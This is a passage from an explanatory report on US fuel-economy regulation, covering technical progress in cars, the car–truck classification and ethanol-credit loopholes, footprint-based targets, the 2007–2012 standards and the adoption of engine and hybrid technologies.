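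Between 1990 and 1995, with cheap gasoline and a fixed standard, the frontier still moved by 2 log points a year, so some progress evidently needed neither a rising standard nor expensive fuel. If the normal pace was 1.6 points a year, standards and fuel prices account for only about 11 of the 18.5 points gained from 1980 to 1985. This estimate is rough because even a fixed standard gives firms some reason to develop efficient engines. A firm needs better technology to sell powerful cars at 27.5 mpg than to sell weak ones.

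The freeze in the standards made this use of technology easy. With technology improving by 1.6 log points a year, a carmaker could raise horsepower by about 6 percent annually with no change in weight or mpg, and so no change in its compliance.

### Counting acceleration and features

Knittel's equation misses some progress because it holds weight and horsepower constant, while buyers care more about how quickly a car reaches 60 mph and how much room and equipment it has. MacKenzie's 2013 MIT doctoral thesis, *Fuel Economy Regulations and Efficiency Technology Improvements in U.S. Cars Since 1975*, found that newer cars accelerate 20 to 30 percent faster than 1970s cars with similar specifications. They also use lighter materials and body designs, so a car with the size and equipment of a 1975 model would now weigh much less.

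MacKenzie therefore held acceleration time constant instead of horsepower. He then made a second adjustment for the weight that modern construction would have saved if cars had not gained size and features, such as safety, emissions and comfort equipment. He measured progress as the cut in fuel used per mile from 1975 to 2009:

- with weight and horsepower held at 1975 levels, about 50 percent;
- with weight and acceleration held at 1975 levels, nearly 60 percent;
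- with acceleration, size and features held at 1975 levels, about 70 percent.

A 70 percent cut means more than three times the mpg. Carmakers actually cut fuel use per mile by about half.

The first of these figures supports Knittel's work. MacKenzie used EPA data and an equation much like Knittel's, and estimated a gain of 0.503 from 1980 to 2006, almost the same as the 0.512 from Knittel's closest version. The last figure is less certain because MacKenzie had no data on each model's features and relied on separate estimates of how much features weigh and how much weight lighter construction saves. Different parts of the thesis give that saving as anywhere from 35 to 46 percent of a car's weight. He also calculated most acceleration times from a formula based on a sample of test cars.

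The two sets of trade-offs are similar once engine power is taken into account. MacKenzie and Heywood (2015), in *Quantifying efficiency technology improvements in U.S. cars from 1975–2009*, report that 1 percent more weight raises fuel use by 0.69 percent, well above Knittel's 0.42. Their figure is higher because a heavier car needs a stronger engine to accelerate as fast. If weight, horsepower and torque all rise by 1 percent, Knittel's coefficients add up to a fuel-economy loss of about 0.73 percent. MacKenzie and Heywood also find that cutting the time to 60 mph by 1 percent raises fuel use by 0.44 percent.

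Before 1990, technology could have cut fuel use per mile by 5 percent a year, and carmakers achieved about 80 percent of that reduction. From 1990 to 2009, the possible reduction fell to 2.1 percent a year, and carmakers achieved only 34 percent of it. Over those 19 years, fuel use per mile could have fallen by about a third, but it fell by only about 11 percent.

The thesis breaks the same calculation into shorter periods. From 1975 to 1980, carmakers turned all of the potential into fuel savings, and apparently a little more. From 1980 to 1985 they turned only about half into savings, even though the standard was still rising. In the late 1990s the share was negative, because the average new car used slightly more fuel than before. The share rose to about 75 percent from 2005 to 2009, when gasoline prices were high.

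The car standard is unlikely to have caused the rebound, since it was still 27.5 mpg. Carmakers may have been preparing for the stricter standards that Congress approved in 2007, but most of the 2005 to 2009 models were too far along in development for that to have had much effect. So fuel prices seem to have strongly affected how carmakers used their technology. The early 1980s are consistent with this, since gasoline was getting cheaper for most of that period. Unlike a price, a standard sets a minimum, and a firm that has reached it can use any further progress as it likes.

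### Comparing one carmaker with another

National averages can't separate the effect of standards from that of fuel prices in the early years, so MacKenzie also compared individual carmakers. In any year, some fleets were below the next year's standard while others were well above it. If standards speed up technology, the fleets further below the standard should have improved faster. For 29 fleets from 1978 to 2008, he estimated the yearly gain in mpg at constant weight and power, and checked whether it rose with the fleet's shortfall or with the price of gasoline.

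Shortfalls had no reliable effect on the technology in the cars that firms offered. When the cars were weighted by sales, some versions of the analysis linked each mpg of shortfall to extra progress of 0.3 to 0.9 percent a year, but the link was no longer significant after controlling for the mix of cars in each fleet. Higher gasoline prices went with faster progress in most of the sales-weighted versions, but the size of the effect varied more than threefold.

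MacKenzie gives several reasons not to conclude that standards had no effect. Firms redesign a model only every four to seven years, so a shortfall this year can't do much to next year's cars. Credits also let a firm spread a shortfall over several years. (He tried three-year intervals as well and still found nothing.)

The design can also miss the law's effect on firms that act early. If a carmaker sees a stricter standard coming and introduces better engines two years ahead, it has no shortfall when the standard rises, so the analysis treats it as having improved without any pressure. The law would then look ineffective because firms had responded to it so well. Comparing firms can also miss effects that they share. If suppliers develop cheaper fuel injection because Detroit needs it, Toyota and Honda can buy it too.

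MacKenzie suggests that standards changed the direction of technology in cars rather than its speed. Without the law, carmakers would have improved their engines at much the same rate but used more of the improvement for power. This is compatible with Greene's finding that the standards raised mpg, because Greene measured mpg and not technology. If MacKenzie is right, the standards forced less engineering than one would infer from the mpg figures. The evidence that standards force technology is stronger for later rules. Klier and Linn (2016), in *The effect of vehicle fuel economy standards on technology adoption*, found that more recent US and European standards increased the rate at which firms adopted technology as well as changing its direction.

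### Whether the extra power was a loss

The average car on offer took 13.1 seconds to reach 60 mph in 1980 and 8.1 seconds in 2006, a change many buyers presumably liked. The Christian Science Monitor's *How do consumers use engine efficiency* says consumers used most of the efficiency gains to get bigger, faster cars.

This choice cost each driver fairly little. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year uses about 443 gallons at 27.1 mpg and 314 at 38.2 mpg. At $2 a gallon, the difference is about $260 a year. In return, the driver gets more than twice the horsepower and a heavier car. A buyer who accepts that trade isn't obviously making a mistake. If a standard had forced carmakers to deliver 38 mpg, the slower acceleration would have been a real loss to buyers, even though it would not have appeared in the price of the car. In *Technological Change, Vehicle Characteristics, and the Opportunity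 Costs of Fuel Economy Standards*, Klier and Linn (2013) examine this kind of loss and argue that earlier assessments also failed to account properly for the effect of standards on technology adoption.

But buyers' choices don't show whether the country was better off. Congress passed the law to reduce oil imports, and a driver choosing a faster car has no reason to consider its effect on the nation's imports or on carbon dioxide emissions. Extra weight also endangers people in lighter cars, so some families may have bought heavier cars mainly because other people were buying them.

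Buyers also did not choose all of the added weight. MacKenzie estimates that new features added 135 kilograms to the average car between 1990 and 2009, and that without them the same technology could have cut fuel use by 6 percent. The features include safety and emissions equipment, and the law required some of it, so a buyer in 2006 could not get a new car without airbags.

Knittel doesn't say whether the trade was worthwhile, and his data aren't enough to judge. That would require knowing how much buyers valued the extra power and how much their fuel use harmed everyone else.

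## 1975 to 2011: how the rules for trucks and vehicle size changed the fleet

NHTSA's regulations define a light truck by its shape and equipment, not its use. A vehicle qualifies if it has an open cargo bed, more room for cargo than for people, or rear seats that come out to leave a flat floor. It can also qualify as an off-road vehicle if it meets four of five clearance requirements, such as 20 centimeters between the road and the underbody, and has either four-wheel drive or a loaded weight above 6,000 pounds. Most minivans qualified because of their seats and most sport-utility vehicles because of their clearance, though many families used them as cars.

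By 1996 the standard was 27.5 mpg for cars and 20.7 mpg for light trucks. Vehicles with a loaded weight above 8,500 pounds were exempt, so Knittel left them out of his data. The exemption covered some very large sport-utility vehicles, such as the Ford Excursion.

A firm could raise both of its averages by moving a vehicle from one class to the other. Suppose it builds 100,000 small cars that get 30 mpg, 100,000 wagons that get 24, and 100,000 pickups that get 19.5.

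| | Car average (standard 27.5) | Truck average (standard 20.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Wagon counts as a car | 26.7 mpg | 19.5 mpg |
| Wagon counts as a truck | 30.0 mpg | 21.5 mpg |

The firm builds the same vehicles in both cases, but it misses both standards in the first and meets both in the second. This is because the wagon uses a lot of fuel for a car but little for a truck.

For model year 2005, Subaru raised the ground clearance of the Outback sedan and wagon so that both would count as light trucks. The New York Times reported in January 2004 that it did so largely to avoid the tougher rules for cars. Chrysler's PT Cruiser, a small retro-styled wagon, counted as a light truck because it had removable seats and a flat floor. It got better mileage than most of Chrysler's other trucks, so each one sold made it easier for the company to sell large pickups.

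### What the shift did to the average

Light trucks were about 20 percent of sales in 1980 and over 51 percent in 2004. Greene calculated what this had cost by 1996, when new cars averaged 28.5 mpg, trucks 20.5 and the whole fleet 24.6. The truck share had risen from 22.6 percent in 1978 to 40.5 percent. He kept the 1996 mpg figures and restored the 1978 shares:

1 ÷ (0.774/28.5 + 0.226/20.5) = 26.2 mpg

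The shift toward trucks lowered the average by 1.6 mpg, so the fleet burned about 6 percent more fuel per mile. With the 2004 truck share and the same mpg figures, the average would be lower still, at about 23.8 mpg.

The calculation assumes that people who switched to trucks would otherwise have bought average cars. Many would probably have bought big sedans or station wagons, which would make the true loss smaller.

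Part of the loss came from trucks improving less than cars. ACEEE, the energy-efficiency council, put the gap between car and truck mpg at 15 percent in 1977 and 25 percent in the early 1990s. Greene thinks the failure to set equally challenging standards for trucks lowered the fleet average by about 1 mpg, but the estimate his table supports varies widely with the starting year. If truck mpg had risen by the same percentage as car mpg since 1975, the 1996 fleet would have averaged 26.8 mpg even with all the extra trucks, 2.2 more than it did. Starting in 1978 reduces the gain to 0.8, because cars improved much faster than trucks between 1975 and 1978, before trucks had a standard.

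### Whether the standards pushed buyers into trucks

Klier and Linn (2011), in *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Standards and the Market for New Vehicles*, say it is "widely believed" that the original standards led firms to sell more trucks at the expense of cars. Greene is less sure, noting that the truck share was already rising long before the standards. He attributes the steep increase after 1982 mainly to two successful inventions, the minivan and the modern sport-utility vehicle. Carmakers may have developed these because trucks faced a looser fuel-economy standard and looser exhaust rules, or because they were exempt from the gas-guzzler tax. Carmakers may also have been responding to rising incomes and to baby boomers with children. Greene doesn't think statistics can settle the question.

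The fine gives a rough measure of the incentive to classify a vehicle as a truck. If a firm's fleet exactly meets a standard of S mpg, adding one vehicle that gets f mpg has the same effect as missing the standard by 1 mpg on S(S/f − 1) vehicles. For a 20-mpg vehicle in the car fleet, that is 10.3 vehicles, or about $515 at the original rate of $50 per mpg per vehicle. In the truck fleet it is 0.7 vehicles, or about $36, so classifying the vehicle as a truck saved the firm around $480.

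A few hundred dollars was plenty to justify raising a car's suspension by an inch or so. But it was a small part of the price, so it seems too little to explain why half the country's buyers ended up with trucks. The incentive was stronger for a firm that thought it had to meet the standard and could not just pay the fine. In 1985, General Motors and Ford were considering limits on sales of their big cars. A family that couldn't find a large station wagon had a good reason to look at a minivan.

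Cheap gasoline also helped trucks, whose share of sales grew while prices were low in the late 1980s and 1990s and fell when fuel became expensive. By 2011, cars were back to about 65 percent of sales, according to *How Much Do Regulations for Fuel Economy and Emissions Incentivize the Production*, an article in the environmental economics magazine *Resources*. That figure overstates the change in what people bought, because NHTSA had just reclassified many two-wheel-drive sport-utility vehicles as cars. The truck standard had also been rising since 2005.

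Klier and Linn cite an estimate by the economist Shanjun Li that 12 percent of the light trucks sold in 2006 were due to an "arms race", in which buyers wanted protection against other people's trucks. Each truck made smaller vehicles less safe, a harm Li valued at roughly $2,000. If Li is right, any early push toward trucks, from the standards or anything else, would have led still more people to buy trucks for protection.

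The car-truck boundary clearly changed the design of vehicles near it, and it made the wider shift cheaper for carmakers. But most of the shift probably came from buyers who liked the new vehicles and could afford to fuel them.

### The ethanol credit

Carmakers could also raise their averages by building vehicles that could run on ethanol. The Alternative Motor Fuels Act of 1988 offered them extra mpg for flexible-fuel vehicles, which can burn either gasoline or E85 (85 percent ethanol and 15 percent gasoline). Congress was trying to break a deadlock in which carmakers would not build such vehicles until there was fuel for them, and fuel companies would not supply the fuel until there were vehicles.

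The formula counted a gallon of E85 as only 0.15 gallons of fuel and assumed that owners would use E85 for half their miles. A truck that got 20 mpg on gasoline and 15 on E85 was rated at 15 ÷ 0.15, or 100 mpg, on E85. The harmonic mean of 20 and 100 is 33.3, so a truck that got 20 mpg in practice entered the fleet average at 33.3. The law limited the total benefit to 1.2 mpg per fleet through model year 2004.

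Carmakers sold no dual-fuel light trucks in 1997, but by 2000 almost 8 percent of the light trucks they built could use two fuels, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Effects of the Alternative Motor Fuels Act CAFE Incentives Policy* (2002). About 1.2 million vehicles on the road could burn E85, and nine in ten were light trucks. Ford and DaimlerChrysler used the dual-fuel credit to help their truck fleets meet the standard.

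Hardly any of these vehicles used ethanol. The country had 176,000 gasoline stations and 121 places that sold E85, mostly in the Midwest. E85 usually cost more than gasoline for the same energy, and many owners didn't know their vehicles could use it. E85 sales in 2000 replaced about 3.3 million gallons of gasoline, or fewer than three gallons for each of the 1.2 million vehicles. A station needed about 200 regular customers to make an E85 pump profitable, but the vehicles were spread across the country. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, cites evidence that 87 percent of them went to states where at most 1 percent of stations sold E85.

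The department concluded that the credit had raised petroleum use by about 1 percent if carmakers had used it to relax the standard for their other vehicles. It could not tell whether they had, because without the credit they might have sold the same vehicles and paid fines. It suggested basing the credit on the ethanol that drivers actually used. But in a rule in the Federal Register (2004), it extended the existing credit for four more model years and reduced the maximum to 0.9 mpg.

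Anderson and Sallee (2011), in *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation*, used the flexible-fuel credit to estimate the cost of raising fuel economy, which carmakers don't disclose. A profit-seeking firm will use whichever way of complying is cheaper. If it makes some flexible-fuel vehicles and could make more, the last mile per gallon it gets from the credit should cost the same as the last one it gets from better engines or smaller cars. The cost of using the credit is fairly easy to observe, so economists can use it to estimate the cost of improving the cars themselves.

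The truck in the example shows how this works. Suppose it costs c dollars to make a truck able to burn ethanol. If the fleet averages A mpg, and the credit raises the truck's official figure from f to f′, the cost of 1 mpg per vehicle is

c ÷ [A² × (1/f − 1/f′)]

Suppose a firm's fleet averages 20.7 mpg, and a truck that gets 20 mpg is credited with 33.3 mpg once it can run on ethanol. Dividing the cost of the ethanol parts per truck by about 8.6 then gives the cost, per vehicle in the fleet, of raising the firm's average by 1 mpg. If the parts cost $100 to $200 per truck, that is roughly $12 to $23.

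Anderson and Sallee estimated that tightening the standard by 1 mpg would have cost carmakers only $9 to $27 per vehicle in recent years. Their 2009 working paper of the same title had put the cost at $8 to $28 for domestic firms, far below other estimates at the time and well below the fine, by then $55 per mpg. The low cost may help explain why American carmakers rarely paid fines. Klier and Linn report that carmakers paid slightly more than $600 million in fines between 1983 and 2002, most of it from small and specialty European firms.

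The method fails for a firm that has reached the limit on the credit, because its other ways of complying could then cost much more. No firm had reached it when the department reported in 2002, though Ford and DaimlerChrysler were approaching the later limit of 0.9 mpg. The method also assumes that firms used the credit whenever it was the cheapest option. If engineers were busy or managers were slow to see the opportunity, a firm might have improved its engines instead, at a higher cost than the credit-based estimate.

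The estimate covers one more mile per gallon on a standard that had hardly moved for years, so it can't be multiplied by ten to get the cost of 10 mpg. The cost was also low partly because the credit was an easy way to comply, and without it the firms would have had to use more expensive methods. Still, the low cost suggests that the frozen standards put little pressure on American carmakers by the early 2000s. It also lowers the estimated value of classifying a vehicle as a truck, to only about $90 to $260 for a 20-mpg vehicle at $9 to $27 per mpg.

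### Targets that depend on size

In 2002, the National Research Council committee that produced the disputed estimate of traffic deaths also criticized the design of the standards. It said that setting the same mileage target for every company rewarded smaller cars and was much harder on a company that sold every size than on one that had started with small cars. The committee thought carmakers had stretched the truck class far beyond its original purpose. It wanted to abolish the ethanol credit and the separate averages for domestic and imported cars, and it suggested basing each vehicle's target on an attribute such as weight.

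NHTSA based the targets on footprint, the area between the four wheels. If targets depended on weight, a carmaker that switched to lighter materials would face a higher target and lose part of the benefit, as Resources' *Research Questions for the Midterm CAFE Review* explains. With footprint-based targets, the carmaker keeps the full benefit. Footprint also suited the argument that size protects people in a crash.

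The agency started with trucks because the 1975 law did not let it restructure the car standard, according to *Passenger Vehicle Fuel Economy*, a 2007 statement from GAO, Congress's audit office. The 2006 truck rule set footprint targets for model years 2008 to 2011. Until 2010 a firm could choose the old kind of standard instead, which was 22.5 mpg for 2008, according to the National Research Council's *Cost, Effectiveness, and Deployment of Fuel Economy Technologies for Light-Duty Vehicles* (2015). Congress extended the approach to cars in 2007.

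The first truck targets followed an S-shaped curve. NHTSA later adopted a simpler form, in which the fuel a vehicle may use per mile rises in a straight line with its footprint:

target = 1 ÷ (c × footprint + d)

For model year 2016 cars, with the footprint in square feet, c is 0.0005308 and d is 0.002573. The line applies between 41 and 56 square feet. Smaller cars all have a target of 41.1 mpg, and larger cars all have a target of 31.0 mpg. Trucks have their own line, where c is 0.0004546 and d is 0.010413.

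| Footprint | Examples | Target as a car | Target as a truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 sq ft | Toyota Prius v, Honda CR-V | 37.8 mpg | 32.4 mpg |
| 55 sq ft | Mercedes S-Class, Range Rover | 31.5 mpg | 28.2 mpg |

For the Prius v, the calculation is 1 ÷ (0.0005308 × 45 + 0.002573), or 37.8 mpg.

A firm's standard is the harmonic mean of the targets for all the vehicles it builds in that class, so a single vehicle can miss its target. A firm that makes equal numbers of 45- and 55-square-foot cars has to average 34.4 mpg. If it drops the larger car, its average goes up, but its standard also rises to 37.8 mpg. Selling smaller cars therefore no longer helps much, and the firm has to make cars of each size more efficient. Klier and Linn cite an estimate by Mark Jacobsen that the old standards caused about 150 deaths a year, and that the new ones would have a much smaller effect because they discourage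 firms from shrinking vehicles.

The reform kept the boundary between cars and trucks, so a crossover with a 45-square-foot footprint still had a target more than 5 mpg lower if it counted as a truck. NHTSA revisited the boundary in 2026.

### The reward for building bigger vehicles

A footprint rule rewards carmakers for making vehicles bigger if its fuel-economy target falls faster with size than real fuel economy does. On the 2016 car curve, increasing a car's footprint from 45 to 55 square feet, or 22 percent, raises the permitted fuel use per mile by 20 percent. By MacKenzie and Heywood's estimate, a car would have to gain about 30 percent in weight to burn that much more fuel at the same acceleration. A car enlarged this much could easily gain less weight than that, particularly if its maker only moved the wheels outward. This comparison ignores air drag, but it suggests that the curve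 was steep enough to reward bigger cars.

Whitefoot and Skerlos tested this in *Design incentives to increase vehicle size* (2012) by simulating competing carmakers. The simulated firms could change a vehicle's dimensions and price, add fuel-saving technology, or trade acceleration for fuel economy. The simulation covered 473 vehicles and 21 scenarios, according to the science news site Science & Enterprise, and vehicles grew in 20 of the scenarios. The average 2014 vehicle grew by 1 to 16 square feet, lowering fuel economy by 1 to 4 mpg. In *CAFE standards create profit incentive for larger vehicles* (2011), a press release about the research, Skerlos compared the lost savings to the emissions of three to ten coal-fired power plants.

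A range of 1 to 16 square feet is too wide to be a useful forecast, and the upper end would make the average car about as large as a full-size pickup. The more important result is that vehicles grew in almost every scenario.

Resources reports that the average footprint of new vehicles rose by about 4 percent, or roughly 2 square feet, between 2011 and 2022. That increase is near the bottom of the simulated range, and it took eleven years. The shift from cars to trucks was much larger, with cars falling from about 65 percent of sales to 40 percent. EPA estimated that larger vehicles and the shift to trucks together raised average emission rates by about 10 percent.

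The same article compares the rules' influence with that of buyers:

| Change to a vehicle | Value in compliance credits, 2022 | Value to buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Footprint from 45 to 55 square feet | $2,700 | $12,000 |
| From car to light truck | $3,100 | $8,900 (for all-wheel drive) |

The credit values assume that making a vehicle larger doesn't affect its fuel economy, so the real reward for growth was smaller. Buyers' demand looks three to four times as strong as that reward, but this doesn't show that demand caused most of the growth after 2011. Buyers already liked roomy vehicles before then, and carmakers had enlarged them until more size was no longer worth its cost. An extra $2,700 could still have made the next few inches profitable. The effect of the credits is also hard to separate from that of the fall in gasoline prices after 2014.

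The evidence is clearer in Japan, where fuel-economy targets depend on weight and fall in steps. A car just above a step has a noticeably easier target than one just below. EPIC's *Fuel Standards Are Supersizing Our Vehicles* shows from decades of sales data that carmakers there cluster their models at the weights where the easier target begins. Buyers have no reason to prefer exactly those weights, so the rule must have caused the clusters. The American curve has no steps, so a similar response would spread smoothly across all sizes and be much harder to see.

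Regulators could have avoided rewarding bigger vehicles by combining a flat standard with credit trading, though that would have rewarded firms for selling smaller ones. *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018) reports research in which that combination saved more fuel than footprint targets and cost less. NHTSA accepted the less efficient footprint rule partly to protect people in crashes, and partly because a flat standard would have cost the makers of large vehicles much more than their rivals.

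## 2007 to 2016: the standards tighten and new technology spreads

According to Knittel, gasoline prices rose by more than 70 percent between 2004 and 2008, and the average fuel economy of new cars rose by roughly 10 percent while the car standard was still frozen. That works out to a little under 0.2 percent more mpg for each 1 percent rise in price, close to the later estimates from the oil shocks.

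High fuel prices also led Congress to take up fuel economy again. President George W. Bush asked for a 20 percent cut in gasoline use within ten years, and on December 19, 2007, he signed the Energy Independence and Security Act. It required fuel economy to rise starting in 2011, so that cars and light trucks together would average at least 35 mpg by model year 2020, an increase of about 40 percent. Members from carmaking districts warned that this would raise prices and hurt a struggling industry. But after Congress dropped higher taxes on oil companies and a renewable-energy requirement for electric utilities from the bill, the Senate passed it 86 to 8.

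That April, the Supreme Court had opened a second route to regulation by ruling in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases count as pollutants under the Clean Air Act. Before EPA could set limits for cars, it had to decide whether the gases endangered the public, and in December 2009 it found that they did. Klier and Linn report that cars and light trucks emitted 65 percent of the greenhouse gases from transportation, which produced 28 percent of the national total. These vehicles therefore produced about 18 percent of US emissions.

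From model year 2012, carmakers had to meet an EPA limit on carbon dioxide as well as the CAFE standard. Burning a gallon of gasoline produces about 8,900 grams of carbon dioxide, so for a gasoline car the two rules measure almost the same thing. BMW and Mercedes-Benz had regularly missed the CAFE standard for cars and paid the fine. Carmakers didn't have that option with the EPA limit, which came under the Clean Air Act. Klier and Linn put that law's penalties at orders of magnitude above NHTSA's. EPA gave extra time to firms that sold few models and had been used to paying fines.

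### Why carmakers agreed

In the spring of 2009 the Obama administration moved the deadline for roughly 35 mpg from 2020 to 2016. In April 2010 EPA and NHTSA issued joint rules with the new deadline. The major carmakers cooperated with these rules and with stricter ones in 2012, according to *Federal Vehicle Standards*, an overview from the climate-policy organization C2ES.

General Motors and Chrysler went bankrupt in 2009 and survived on federal money, which made it hard for them to oppose the administration on fuel economy. But the bailouts can't fully explain why carmakers agreed to tighter standards, because companies that needed no rescue also agreed.

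California gave all of the carmakers a reason to accept the agreement. It is the only state that may set its own limits on vehicle emissions, if EPA grants a waiver, and other states may adopt those limits. States that follow at least some of California's rules now account for about 40 percent of US car sales. A carmaker that defeated the federal rules might therefore have faced a separate standard in a large part of the market. Because California joined the agreement, carmakers could plan for one coordinated set of targets.

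The terms of EPA's program also helped. Firms could move credits between their own cars and trucks, trade them with one another, and earn early credits in model years 2009 to 2011. Each firm could count its first 200,000 electric cars as emitting nothing. The generous credit for vehicles that could burn ethanol continued through 2015. After that, only the ethanol that drivers actually used would count.

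The 2012 rules initially required smaller emissions cuts from light trucks than from cars. The yearly targets listed by DieselNet imply cuts of about 5.2 percent a year for cars from 2016 to 2020, but only 2.5 percent for light trucks. Trucks had to improve faster than cars only from 2021 on, and the agencies had promised to review the targets for 2022 to 2025 by April 2018. A company that made its money on pickups could therefore accept the early targets and hope to renegotiate the later ones.

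### What 54.5 mpg meant

The best-known number in the 2012 rules was 54.5 mpg by 2025, converted from EPA's target of 163 grams of carbon dioxide per mile. Neither agency expected drivers to get close to that mileage.

| | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA's carbon dioxide target, converted to mpg | 35.5 | 54.5 |
| CAFE standard | 34.1 | 48.7–49.7 |
| CAFE average expected after credits and fines | | 46.8 |
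| Approximate mpg on the window sticker | 26 | 36 |

The first drop, from 54.5 to about 49, comes largely from air conditioning. EPA let carmakers count better air conditioners toward the carbon dioxide target, including ones that leaked less refrigerant or used a less harmful kind. Reducing refrigerant leaks helps the climate but doesn't save gasoline. The next drop, to 46.8, reflects the credits carmakers would use and the fines they would pay instead of improving their cars.

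The last drop comes from the difference between fuel economy in the laboratory and on the road. Klier and Linn cite an estimate that a car rated at 35 mpg for CAFE shows 26 or 27 on its window sticker, which puts the 2016 standard at about 26. The 36 mpg for 2025 is a later EPA estimate, so the headline number for that year was about 50 percent higher than what a buyer would have seen on the sticker.

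Even the 163 grams was a forecast, because the rules set a target for each vehicle according to its class and footprint, and the national average depended on what people bought. The original figures imply that the agencies expected about a third of new vehicles in 2025 to be light trucks. When EPA recalculated the average under the same 2012 rules with a truck share of 53 percent, it got 180 grams, or 50 mpg. The higher truck share alone explains about 12 of the 17 extra grams, and larger vehicles within each class probably explain much of the rest.

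NHTSA's figures for the last four model years, 2022 to 2025, were only estimates of what it might later require, because the law let it set CAFE standards for no more than five model years at a time. EPA's limits for those years were final, subject to the review.

### How far the targets lay beyond proven methods

Knittel used his estimates of past progress to work out what meeting the new standards would require. He started from the 2006 average of 25.8 mpg and varied the pace of technological progress, the share of cars, and vehicle weight and power.

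Even with average technological progress, fuel economy would fall to 24.3 mpg by 2016 if weight and power kept growing as they had since 1980. If they stopped growing, fuel economy would reach 30.9 mpg in 2016 and 33.2 in 2020. Meeting the 2007 Act's 35 mpg target would then take only a modest further change, such as carmakers reversing a quarter of the growth in weight and power since 1980, or buyers raising cars' share of sales from 43 to about 60 percent. To reach 35.5 mpg by 2016, carmakers would have to reverse about half of that growth. Knittel concluded that this target was attainable but required real "downsizing".

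That conclusion depends on the assumed pace of technical progress and the target, and both are open to question. If technology improved as fast as it did in the best quarter of years in his data, the fleet would reach 34.1 mpg by 2016 with no change in weight, power or mix. That matches the CAFE standard for that year, excluding air-conditioning credits. So carmakers could meet the 2010 rules by progressing at a pace they had reached before, provided they used all of that progress to save fuel.

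The last column uses the same arithmetic to show roughly how ambitious each target was. It gives the yearly gain in mpg the fleet would need from 2006 to meet the target if weight, power and mix stayed the same.

| Target | Year | Gain needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 35 mpg (2007 Act) | 2020 | 2.2% |
| 34.1 mpg (2010 rules) | 2016 | 2.8% |
| 46.8 mpg (2012 rules, after credits) | 2025 | 3.2% |

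Knittel put the average rate of progress at about 1.8 percent a year. His faster rate, 2.5 percent for cars and 3.1 percent for trucks, would take the fleet to about 44 mpg in 2025. To reach 46.8 mpg, a carmaker that was exactly on target in 2016 would need about 3.6 percent a year for nine years. Cars had last kept up that pace in the early 1980s.

Most engine and gearbox changes raise fuel economy by a few percent each. Knittel cites engineering estimates of 2 to 5 percent for extra valves and 2 to 3 percent for valves whose timing adjusts to driving conditions. At 3 percent each, a car needs about five such changes to match the increase in the standard from 29.7 mpg in 2012 to 34.1 mpg in 2016. Going from 34.1 to 46.8 mpg takes about eleven more, and engineers can't keep adding them because several reduce the same losses.

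Hybrids offered a much larger step. Klier and Linn estimate that a hybrid car uses about 23 percent less fuel than a comparable gasoline car, which means it gets about 30 percent more mpg. Honda had sold a hybrid in the United States since model year 2000. So the 2025 target, like the 1975 one, didn't require a new invention. It was uncertain how much meeting the target would cost, and whether buyers would accept hybrids or electric cars in large numbers if smaller changes weren't enough.

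In 2021, EPA set a limit for 2026 that was stricter than the 2012 rules had been for any given mix of vehicles. According to DieselNet, EPA expected carmakers to meet it mainly with better gasoline engines and gearboxes. It projected that strong hybrids would make up 7 percent of the fleet, mild hybrids 5 percent, and plug-in hybrids and electric cars together 17 percent.

### Engines, gearboxes and hybrids

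Direct injection sprays gasoline straight into the cylinder, whereas older fuel-injection systems mix it with air before it enters the cylinder. The gasoline cools the air as it evaporates, which makes the mixture less likely to ignite too early. Engineers can then design the engine to compress the mixture more, which gets more work from the same amount of fuel.

Direct injection works especially well with a turbocharger, which uses exhaust pressure to push more air into the cylinders. More air lets the engine burn more fuel and produce more power, so a carmaker can replace a six-cylinder engine with a four-cylinder one. The smaller engine saves fuel in gentle driving because it has less friction and runs with its throttle further open. The turbocharger supplies extra power when the driver wants to overtake, but frequent use of that power reduces the fuel savings.

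Gearboxes with eight or more speeds let the engine stay closer to its most efficient speed. A continuously variable transmission does the same without fixed gears. Stop-start systems switch the engine off at a red light and restart it when the driver releases the brake. They require a stronger battery and a larger alternator. Cylinder deactivation shuts off some cylinders when the car needs little power.

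A hybrid adds an electric motor and a larger battery. When the car brakes, the motor acts as a generator and charges the battery with energy that ordinary brakes would turn into heat. The motor later uses that energy to help the engine, so the engine can be smaller and run near its best efficiency more of the time. A strong hybrid can drive briefly on electricity alone, but in a mild hybrid, which has a system of 48 volts or less, the motor can only assist the engine.

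The newest Automotive Trends Report from EPA shows how far these technologies have spread.

| Technology | Earlier share of new vehicles | Share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection, alone or combined with the older kind | Very few in 2007 | Almost 80% |
| Gasoline turbochargers | Small numbers | 44% |
| Seven or more gears | | 56% |
| Continuously variable transmissions | | 29% |
| Stop-start without a hybrid system | Under 1% in 2012 | 58% |
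| Hybrids, mild and strong | 4% in 2010, under 2% in 2016 | 15% |
| Plug-in hybrids and battery-electric cars | First widely sold in 2011 | Almost 10% |

The 2024 figures include four years under later rules, so the standards of 2010 and 2012 can't explain all of the change. The share of four-cylinder engines also began to recover in 2005, when gasoline was getting expensive and the car standard was still frozen.

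Adoption doesn't translate directly into mpg either. In 2024, gasoline vehicles with stop-start averaged 24.3 mpg, those without it averaged 26.8, and mild hybrids averaged 23.9. The averages are lower for vehicles with these systems because carmakers fit them mostly to larger vehicles, which use more fuel and where savings are needed more.

Lighter bodies are the hardest change to see in the averages. Replacing ordinary steel with stronger steel or aluminum saves weight, but carmakers also built larger vehicles with more equipment. The average new vehicle weighed 4,354 pounds in 2024, and average weight and power have both generally risen since 2004 (EPA, 2026). Carmakers didn't carry out the general downsizing that Knittel thought the 2016 target would require.

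EPA finds that gasoline engines have gained about 0.02 horsepower per cubic inch of displacement every year for 50 years, through fuel shocks, frozen standards and new standards. This supports MacKenzie's view that regulation affects how carmakers use technical progress more than how fast it comes. The support is limited because power for a given engine size is only one part of efficiency, and a constant yearly gain is a smaller percentage each year.

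### Which technologies and costs the forecasts got wrong

Shortly before the 2012 rules, Knittel listed technologies "waiting in the wings": better hybrids, plug-in hybrids, camless engines, lower engine friction, higher-voltage electrical systems and improved air conditioning. EPA does not track camless engines, which would open their valves electronically. Plug-in hybrids had reached 2.5 percent of production by 2024. Direct injection and stop-start, which the list leaves out, are now in most new vehicles. Cylinder deactivation, which he thought was becoming more common, peaked in 2021 and had fallen to 13 percent by 2024.

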